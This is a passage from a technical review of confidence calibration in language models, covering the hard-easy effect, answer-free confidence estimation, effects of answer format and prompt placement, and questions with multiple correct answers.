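The best possible guesses would be 56.8% accurate, so both groups guessed ages almost as well as anyone could, but they differed in how well they judged their chances of being right.

### How damped confidence produces both errors

A straight line through the results for the smallest and largest radius has a slope of

(80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) ≈ 0.56

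so confidence rises by only 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. The line meets perfect calibration where confidence equals accuracy, at about 66%. One can therefore write it as

confidence ≈ 0.56 × accuracy + 0.44 × 66%

The models' confidence behaves like a weighted average of the true probability and a fixed default of 66%, with the default getting a little less than half the weight. The default raises confidence when the true probability is far below 66% and lowers it when the true probability is far above, so overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones could have the same cause. Two data points can't show whether the relation is linear, but they are enough to show that confidence changes less than accuracy.

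The hard-easy coefficients in the table measure this damping for each group of models. Each coefficient is the increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable accuracy. Since the models' guesses were close to the best possible, the coefficient is roughly 1 − b, where b is the slope of confidence against accuracy. Reasoning models, at 0.168, changed their confidence by about 83 points for every 100-point change in accuracy, and chat models, at 0.732, by about 27. The extremes were DeepSeek-R1 at 0.053, whose confidence changed almost as much as its accuracy, and Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996, whose confidence hardly depended on the radius. The mean over all 11 models is 0.48, which implies a slope of 0.52, close to the 0.56 from the endpoints.

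The split between reasoning and chat models is less clean than the averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, about the same as the reasoning model GPT-o3 (0.189). Both scored 96.5% on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where long reasoning helps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, both labelled reasoning models, scored only 42% and 45%, close to the chat models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Claude models probably ran without their extended reasoning. If so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached its coefficient of 0.180 without it, and reasoning at length is not the only way to reduce the damping.

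Memorized life tables could also explain part of the difference. In the study, a model checked 8,261 responses for signs that the responding model had memorized the specific figures, and it found strong evidence in 22.3% of them. The share was about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and zero for GPT-4o. Among responses with no such evidence, the mean coefficients hardly changed, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. However, this leaves 45 questions or fewer for three of the five reasoning models, and GPT-o3's coefficient rises from 0.189 to 0.412 on its remaining 36. The damping in chat models is well established, but it is less certain how much smaller it would be in reasoning models that had not been trained on the tables.

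### Which explanations survive

LifeEval avoids several artefacts that affect research on people. Its accuracy values come from life tables, so chance errors in accuracy can't enter both axes. For the same reason, Merkle's ideal judge would show no effect on LifeEval. The questions were not chosen for being surprising, and the task stays the same as the radius changes.

The limits of the confidence scale remain a possible cause, since a model that should state 9.6% has far more room to err upwards than downwards, but this effect is probably small. Juslin and colleagues estimate that the random error in people's confidence ratings has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the models' errors were normally distributed and just as large, cutting off their ratings at 0% and 100% would raise the mean from 9.6% to about 12% at the low end and lower it from 92.0% to about 89.5% at the high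 end. The observed means were much further off, at 34.2% and 80.5%.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* attributes the effect to regression to the mean, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. But noise in the stated confidences averages out over many questions with the same radius, except near the ends of the scale, so noise alone wouldn't flatten the line when the true probabilities are known. Uncertainty about how hard the question is would flatten it. For example, a forecaster who has only a vague idea of how widely lifespans vary does best to stay near a typical value. This damping is a real property of the models' confidence, and anyone who relies on that confidence will suffer from it, whether or not one calls it a bias.

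Sensible caution of this kind also can't fully explain the pattern. If it did, the line would cross perfect calibration near the models' average accuracy, about 53%, but it crosses at 66%. At average accuracy the line is about 5 points too high, so the models are somewhat overconfident in general, in addition to the damping.

### The same pattern on ordinary questions

The study's five other question sets come closer than LifeEval to testing whether a model can judge its own mistakes. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia and SciQ has science questions. SAT-EN asks about reading passages from a college admission test, and LSAT-AR contains the logic puzzles mentioned above. In HaluEval, the prompt presents a ready-made answer as the model's own and asks how likely it is to be right. Averaging the results published for each of the 11 models gives these figures:

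| Question set | Mean accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. They were overconfident on BoolQ even at 82% accuracy, so the 66% crossing point is specific to LifeEval and doesn't apply to language models in general. HaluEval fits the pattern only loosely, because its 52% is the share of the researchers' supplied answers that were correct and doesn't measure how hard the models found the questions.

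The sets also differ in subject and number of options, which could affect confidence for reasons other than difficulty. LSAT-AR avoids this problem because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models averaged 96% accuracy and 94% confidence, while the other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. Accuracy therefore differed by 59 points between the groups and confidence by only 16, a slope of about 0.27, which happens to match the chat models' slope on LifeEval. The accuracy gap is far too large to be due to chance on 86 questions.

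The mathematics results of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, show the same lag in a model trained specifically to state its confidence.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Confidence may change too little with difficulty because producing an answer raises a model's confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* with a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model reads ten questions and, without answering any, estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers the same questions in a separate prompt. Like P(IK), the estimate comes before any answer, but it needs no training.

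Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. When the models gave an answer and a confidence together, as is usual, their confidence depended only weakly on difficulty. GPT-4o was right 72.0% of the time on high school physics, with a calibration error of 20.6 points, and 35.0% of the time on expert chemistry, with an error of 48.5 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 93% in physics and 84% in chemistry, a drop of 9 points for a 37-point drop in accuracy. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with published data on people and found the models less sensitive to difficulty.

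Answer-free estimates were much better on hard questions. GPT-4o's error on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 points to 16.1. Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, calibration error fell from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The published table has the averages for Claude and GPT-4o in each other's rows. These figures follow from the individual results.)

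The method both leaves out the answer and groups questions in tens, so either change could explain the improvement. When the models answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had got right, the average errors were 24.7 points for Llama, 38.7 for Claude and 17.9 for GPT-4o. Grouping therefore isn't the explanation, and leaving out the answer does seem to matter. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because producing an answer crowds out the assessment of difficulty, so the model falls back on a standard level of confidence, but they didn't test this.

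Lowering every confidence score by the same amount reduces calibration error on hard questions where a model is overconfident, but increases it where confidence was already about right. A lower error on hard questions therefore doesn't by itself show that confidence follows difficulty more closely. A uniform drop seems to be much of what happened with Llama, whose calibration error on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points even though it answered 90% of those questions correctly. For GPT-4o, the relation between confidence and accuracy did become steeper.

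Two sets of 100 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o answered without seeing any options, show the difference clearly.

| GPT-4o | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer and confidence together | 74% | 31% |
| Confidence, answer and confidence together | 77% | 87% |
| Accuracy, answer-free method | 74% | 36% |
| Confidence, answer-free method | 75% | 25% |

As questions got harder, confidence rose by 10 points with the ordinary prompt while accuracy fell by 43. With the answer-free prompt, confidence fell by 50 points and accuracy by 38, so confidence fell slightly too far. The samples were small and covered a single model, but in this test the order of the questions affected how confidence changed with difficulty as well as how high it was overall.

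The same study shows that confidence can easily change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A model's confidence rose when it was prompted to act as an expert and fell when it was prompted to act as a layman, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

### When accuracy and calibration error seem unrelated

Kadavath and colleagues reported no visible link between accuracy and calibration error across BIG-Bench, which seems to contradict all this. If confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, one might expect hard tasks to have higher calibration error.

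More recent reasoning models do show a link between accuracy and calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models to state their confidence on five benchmarks. Calibration error fell steeply as accuracy rose. The correlation was about −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four. These correlations are rough because each is based on only five benchmarks, but all four were negative.

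Part of the disagreement comes from how calibration is measured. Binned calibration error has no sign, so it treats 10 points of overconfidence and 10 points of underconfidence alike. The next table compares two imaginary models on four tasks, assuming for simplicity that each model has a single confidence level per task. One model's confidence is always 96%. The other's follows the LifeEval line, with a slope of 0.56 and a crossing point at 66%.

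| Accuracy on the task | Calibration error, always 96% | Overconfidence, damped | Calibration error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 60 | +13 | 13 |
| 56% | 40 | +4 | 4 |
| 76% | 20 | −4 | 4 |
| 96% | 0 | −13 | 13 |

For the model that always states 96%, calibration error and accuracy have a correlation of exactly −1. Mei and colleagues explain their own result this way, since their models' confidence was mostly above 85%, even on wrong answers. The damped model has a strong hard-easy effect, but its correlation is 0. A plot of unsigned error against accuracy can therefore fail to show the effect at all if the tasks lie on both sides of the point where confidence equals accuracy. Signed overconfidence for each BIG-Bench task would show whether that happened.

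It may well not have happened, because Kadavath and colleagues also used a different source of confidence. They used the probabilities that models trained only to predict text gave to lettered answer options, a format that itself improves calibration. Mei and colleagues and the LifeEval study used verbalized confidence from models with much further training. There is little reason to expect the two sources to respond to difficulty in the same way.

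*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with answer probability for 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight tasks with fixed options. Across the questions within a task, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than models without that training (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be chance), but their stated confidence had a clearly higher calibration error (0.287 against 0.191).

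Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the two sources agree better on easier tasks, but the result is uncertain. Across the eight tasks, agreement rose by 0.36 per unit of accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. Without one unusual task, in which the model picks out funny misspellings of names, the slope is 1.07 and the interval just excludes zero. Dropping a task after seeing its result is a weak basis for a claim, and they present the second estimate only as a check.

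The study found that many models put nearly all their stated confidences close to the top of the scale, so their confidence can't change much with question difficulty. When stated confidence was more spread out, it tended to follow answer probability better, but the gap between the two was often larger as well. A wider range therefore helps with ranking answers but doesn't guarantee calibration.

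Answer probability is a less useful measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers, because a model that has just written "therefore the answer is C" will give the letter C a very high probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* ran into this problem when it planned to compare answer probability with stated confidence. The BIG-Bench result doesn't carry over to models that reason first, which is how most people now use them.

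### Reasoning effort and newer models

More reasoning does not always cure the hard-easy effect, though LifeEval might suggest that it does. Mei and colleagues found that the result depends on whether the reasoning helps the model answer. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of expert science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy hardly rose and calibration error grew. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, extra reasoning made it more confident in its wrong answers, and calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

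This is compatible with LifeEval, where a model can reason from the radius and what it knows about lifespans to the chance that its guess is close enough. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and a longer argument for a wrong answer can look like more support for it. Asking a fresh copy of the model to read the reasoning and look for flaws worked better in some cases. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

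The newest models behave differently from earlier ones. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, and recall of single words from well-known books.

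The better models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, where a simple hard-easy effect would have made them most overconfident. They tended to state 25%, the chance of a random guess being right, but were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Its Brier score of 0.103 equaled Gemini 3.1 Pro's and was far below the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. With only 50 questions of each kind, small gaps between confidence and accuracy may be due to chance.

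A recent release date doesn't guarantee this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Most of its confidence values were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions and severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall. So it could lower its confidence when a question's wording made clear that nobody could be expected to know the answer, but it failed to do so when a question looked answerable and the only sign of difficulty was the model's own tendency to get such questions wrong.

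## How the answer format changes measured confidence

Of the tests described so far, MMLU lists four options for each question, while CalibratedMath and SimpleQA require the model to write its own answer. Listing options usually raises accuracy by making a question easier. It also changes what a researcher can learn from the model's probabilities. Each question in this section has one correct answer.

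### Why lettered options help

Suppose a model reads "What is the capital of France?", followed by the options (A) Rome, (B) Paris and (C) Berlin, and has to reply with a letter. Its reply is a single token, so the probability of "B" is the probability of the whole answer, and researchers don't need to multiply token probabilities or correct for length. Paris can only be written as "B", so its probability isn't split among different wordings. Researchers usually rescale the three letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1.

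Training a base model, one trained only to predict text, penalizes inaccurate next-token probabilities and so tends to make them accurate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that these probabilities are typically well calibrated. When the whole answer is a single token, the token's probability is also the model's confidence in the answer, so that confidence is typically well calibrated too.

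In free text, a model can word the same answer in several ways, so the probability of any one reply can be much lower than the probability of the answer it expresses. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15, it will name Paris 90% of the time, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 0.5.

Free text is also harder to grade. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, uses multiple choice partly because automatic graders of free text often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion.

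### The format experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues compared several formats, mostly on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. BIG-Bench by default lists the choices without letters, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Calibration was worse in that format than when the choices had letters. It improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested MMLU questions with the last option replaced by "none of the above". To choose this option correctly, a model has to reject every concrete option rather than just weigh them against each other. Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on "none of the above" became much worse. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

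Calibration was better with True/False questions. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers took the right answer and one random wrong answer, and asked the model separately whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers in this format was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability the model gave to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%.

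The last experiment concerned a model trained with human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. This training concentrates probability on a few replies, and the model's answer probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues repaired most of this with a temperature, a number T that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. With two options, the effect is to raise the odds to the power 1/T:

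new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At the temperature they used, T = 2.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.71. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature worked for three different tests, though they warned that heavier training might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

### What later models do

Post-training still harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their base versions on MMLU. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The smallest Gemma model answered 58% of the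 questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.42, about what it would get if it always gave its chosen letter a probability near 1.

Temperature scaling has given less consistent results. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude, close to the 2022 value. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied the same formula to the verbalized confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning, on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. This lowers the calibration error of a badly overconfident model, but it can't improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, because the formula preserves the order of the confidences.

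Models also still struggle when the correct answer is "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions where that option makes sense. Scores barely changed when it replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30% to 50% for most models when it replaced the right one. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model that works out the answer first can check whether its answer is listed.

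The change barely affected the models' confidence. The probability GPT-4o mini assigned to the letter it chose dropped by 0.03 on average. The models reasoned before answering, which, as noted earlier, inflates answer probability.

Tam and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on such questions. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none of the above" was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the model choosing that option more often, rather than from recognizing when it is right.

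A model's probabilities for four answer letters add up to 1 after rescaling, but its confidences can add up to more or less than that when it judges each option separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each MMLU option in turn, as either the model's own answer or the user's, and asked for their confidence in it. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should total 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the option was presented as the model's own answer, and from 135% to 243% when it was presented as the user's.

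This preference for answers framed as the model's own persisted with free-text answers. On a version of MMLU without answer options, the framing raised confidence by an average of 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5.2 showed the same preference on the standard multiple-choice version.

### The same answer in a different place

The probability a model gives an answer in free text depends on the text before the answer, and researchers often don't report that text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in 20 settings, testing five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets.

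Kim and Kang asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The model wrote its answer after "Guess:" and its verbalized confidence after "Probability:". Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the verbalized confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only where they read the answer's probability. They took the T-th root of this probability to correct for length. In the "bare" reading, the prompt contained only the question and "Answer:", and the fixed answer followed as the model's reply. In the "Guess:" reading, the answer stayed where the model had originally written it.

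| Average over 20 settings | Answer probability, bare | Answer probability, after "Guess:" | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.149 | 0.732 | (same in both) |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| Calibration error | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

The two readings have nearly equal calibration errors, but the errors are usually in opposite directions. In the bare reading, mean answer probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, while after "Guess:" it was above accuracy in all 20. Which reading is better calibrated therefore depends mostly on how often the model is right. The "Guess:" reading was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

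The rise in AUROC can't come from a general increase in the confidence values. It also changes which source of confidence is better, since verbalized confidence ranks answers better than the bare reading but worse than the "Guess:" reading. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better source by AUROC changed with where the confidence was read, counting only cases where the statistical uncertainty was small enough to identify a better source in both places. The better source by calibration error also changed in 8 settings. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large.

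Kim and Kang then changed the prompt piece by piece. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply had little effect. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the mean answer probability from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. They don't attribute the increases to a single cause, but differences in wording would explain much of them. Without the instruction, a chat model tends to reply in a full sentence, so it gives a bare "Paris" a low probability even if it is very likely to name Paris in that sentence.

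Their multiple-choice variant, in which the models saw four options and replied with a letter, fits this explanation. For four of the five models, the place changed the calibration-error comparison with verbalized confidence by at most 0.057. The AUROC comparison moved by 0.043 on average, against 0.189 in free text, and the same method always had the higher AUROC. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with shifts in calibration error of 0.343 and 0.148 on the two question sets. The bare prompt in this variant already asked for only a letter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the instruction.

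The grading rule also matters. By default, Kim and Kang accept an answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Exact match requires the two to be identical apart from details such as capitalization, and it lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%, excluding one question set on which almost no answer matched exactly. In the bare reading, the stricter rule moved the comparison by 0.181 in favor of answer probability. Answer probability there was mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so the drop in accuracy narrowed the gap for answer probability and widened it for verbalized confidence. After "Guess:", both were above accuracy, so calibration worsened for both and the comparison moved by only 0.005. The choice of place still made a difference of 0.237 in calibration error and 0.235 in AUROC under exact match.

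A system that withholds doubtful answers must use a confidence cut-off chosen with the same prompt it will run on, because an answer probability of 0.5 can be high for one prompt and low for another.

### Grouping free answers by meaning

When confidence is measured by how often sampled answers agree, grouping the answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and grouped those that meant the same thing, using a second language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and graded that group's answer.

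Measured this way, nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered trivia and mathematics questions in free text, with a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. As on BIG-Bench, calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy.

One explanation for why language models can be calibrated about the meaning of their answers is based on the training objective. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right 60% of the time. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording with that meaning, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this improvement if it can estimate which meaning its answer will have before it writes the first word. Two testable predictions follow. Training with other objectives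 can break the calibration, and so can written reasoning, because a model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start.

Both predictions held in many of the tests. Chat models were often overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples reached wrong answers, so its share of the samples stayed well below 100%.

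Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, turned the same idea into a test for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. Their measure, Sem-ECE, takes the share of samples that agree in meaning as the model's confidence and computes the binned calibration error. One version picks the most common answer and measures its share of the same samples. The other picks the answer from one half of the samples and measures its share of the other half.

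Using the same samples to choose an answer and measure confidence in it can inflate that confidence, because the most frequent answer may have led by chance. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and an evaluator draws ten samples. One answer will usually lead, often by 6 to 4 or 7 to 3. The leader's share averages 62%, although each answer's true share is 50%. In ten new samples, the chosen answer's share averages 50%. If the model instead gives one answer 95% of the time, that answer practically always wins, and its share averages 95% whether the samples are reused or new. Reusing samples therefore inflates confidence only on questions where the top answers are nearly tied. These tend to be the hard questions, on which models are already overconfident.

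Using fresh samples also introduces bias. If two answers have true shares of 60% and 40%, the evaluator will sometimes pick the less common one, so the average confidence falls below 60%. For an overconfident model, this reduction lowers the calibration error whether or not it makes the confidence estimate more accurate. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that the held-out version is closer to the result of unlimited sampling only when the top two answers are nearly tied, within about 9 percentage points for 50 samples. When the gap is somewhat wider, the held-out version is further from that result, even though its calibration error looks smaller.

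The tests covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large on SimpleQA, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The held-out version had the lower error in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, while the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam the error was never below 0.44, so these models often repeat the same wrong answer, and counting meanings doesn't restore the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models.

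Verbalized confidence did worse than held-out sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations. The comparison is slightly biased against verbalized confidence because the researchers recorded unreadable confidence values as 100%. The clearest exception was Claude on SimpleQA, where its answers were right 48% of the time and agreed with each other about 84% of the time. Its verbalized confidence had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for sampling.

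### Distractors and chance

Wrong options, or distractors, affect accuracy in two ways. They let a model guess, and they let it recognize or work out an answer that it could not have produced unaided. Chance correction removes the guessing. If a model can answer a share s of the questions and picks at random among K options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/K. Solving for s gives

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

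so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 20% with two options and (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 50% with five. This is the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues applied to their eight tasks.

The formula assumes that each option is right equally often. When this isn't true, a model can score above 1/K by always giving the most common answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, measures accuracy against that strategy. This correction widens the range of scores from 41.3–68.9% to 4.8–50.7%. Raw accuracy rose for all 16 models between the fourth and fifth steps of the test's questions, but after the correction only three of the commercially hosted models improved.

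*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows how distractors, or plausible wrong answers, affect calibration. Six models answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in free text, then again by choosing from the correct answer and three distractors. The corrected column uses the formula above with K = 4.

| Model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, four options | Corrected for chance | Calibration error, free text | Calibration error, four options |
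|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 65% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 54% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 30% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 27% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 26% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 25% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

Guessing explains only part of the gain in accuracy, since accuracy corrected for guessing is still far above accuracy in free text. The pattern suggests that calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed roughly the same. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence went from about 83% in free text to 79% with options for GPT-4o mini, from about 86% to 80% for Llama 3, and from about 80% to somewhere between 70% and 77% for GPT-4o. Chhikara instead concludes that options improve the alignment of confidence by adding external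 constraints. Because the improvement came mostly from higher accuracy, GPT-4o's calibration error of 0.037 with options is weak evidence that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Distractors misled the weaker models far more often, measured by the share of right answers that became wrong when options were added. GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520 right answers, or 9%, and GPT-4 Turbo also lost 9%, while GPT-4o mini and the three open models lost between 28% and 30%. Chhikara reports instead that larger models are more easily distracted. Among answers that switched between right and wrong when options were added, 8% of GPT-4o's switched to wrong, against 4% to 6% for the small open models. This comparison doesn't account for GPT-4o having many more right answers to lose.

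How much answer options help a model depends on the wrong answers among them. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merges the options of several questions into one long list without changing the questions or right answers. Accuracy fell for every model, in one case from 51.3% to 41.1%. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports similar accuracy with and without options, presumably because the patient record already contains the answer. Calibration still varied widely between models in that test. Two Llama models with accuracies of 95.7% and 95.0% had calibration errors of 0.123 and 0.039, respectively.

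### Which comparisons are fair

Two models can be compared fairly when they answer the same questions in the same format and under the same prompt, but the result may hold only for that format. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests self-checking on multiple-choice questions and warns against assuming that it works the same way in free text. The wording of the request can matter too. In *CritiCal* (2025), asking models for their "uncertainty" gave better calibration on open questions, while asking for their "confidence" gave better calibration on multiple choice.

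A comparison of two sources of confidence must use the same answers and labels for both, as Kim and Kang do. They recommend reporting AUROC alongside calibration error, as well as the full prompt used to measure answer probability, the method for combining token probabilities, and the grading rule. When a model judges its own answers, the natural choice is to measure answer probability under the prompt that produced them.

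Researchers also differ in which probabilities they count when they measure calibration. Kadavath and colleagues plot the probabilities of all options in their calibration charts but use only the top option to calculate calibration error, which they note makes the error larger. This choice can double the error. For example, if a model always gives one of four letters a probability of 1 and is right 58% of the time, its error is 0.42 when only the chosen letters are counted. When all four are counted, three quarters of the probabilities are 0, which is off by only 0.14, and the error falls to 0.21.

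Asking about every option separately changes the base rate. With four options and one correct answer, a calibrated model's confidence averages 25%. When the chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested stated percentages in this setup, their average calibration error was 0.61. A model that gave every option 86% would have the same error. The 0.61 figure can't be compared with the error of a model that rates only the answers it chose.

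Calibration is hard to compare across answer formats because accuracy also changes with the format. Correcting accuracy for chance makes difficulty comparable but doesn't solve this problem. Confidence should still be compared with uncorrected accuracy, because a model guessing among five options should state 20% confidence. Brier scores also depend on the number of options. A model that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right scores 0.25 with two options and 0.16 with five.

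Generating questions with adjustable difficulty could help separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. For example, a researcher could give a model subtraction problems with free-text answers and longer ones with four answer options, choose the lengths so that it gets 60% right in both formats, and compare its mean confidence. Repeating this at other accuracies would show whether confidence follows accuracy more closely in one format than in the other. Accuracies much below 25% can't be compared, because a model can reach about 25% by guessing among four options.

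## Questions with several correct answers

Every question in the previous section had one correct answer. When a question has several, sampling agreement and the probability of any one answer can be low even if the model is almost certain to answer correctly, because its probability is divided among the correct answers.

Wang, Ni and colleagues, who introduced the MACE benchmark in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, use two questions to show how agreement among sampled answers can underestimate accuracy when several answers are correct. "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?" has one correct answer, acetaminophen, while "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" has several. In their example, 18 of 20 sampled answers to each question are correct. All 18 correct answers to the first question name acetaminophen,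 so the agreement is 0.9. For the second question, 6 samples name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. The paper puts the confidence there at 0.3, which is acetaminophen's share, although the usual rule of taking the most common answer would give ibuprofen's share, 0.6. Both figures are well below 0.9, the share of samples that are correct.

Sampling agreement estimates how likely the model is to give a particular answer, and those probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The probabilities that the answers are correct can, if several answers are correct at once. A model could reasonably be 95% sure that ibuprofen is a correct answer and 95% sure that acetaminophen is. If m correct answers share a total probability s equally, each one gets

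probability of each answer = s / m

so six correct answers that share 90% get 15% each.

Answer probability has the same problem, even though it is calculated from a single answer. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model asked to name one of them has to divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick" at the first token, so either name gets a lower probability than a sole winner would. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured this spread by the entropy of the first token. For Llama-3.1-70B, the entropy rose from 1.22 on questions with one correct answer to 1.68 on questions with six.

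### Fifteen methods on MACE

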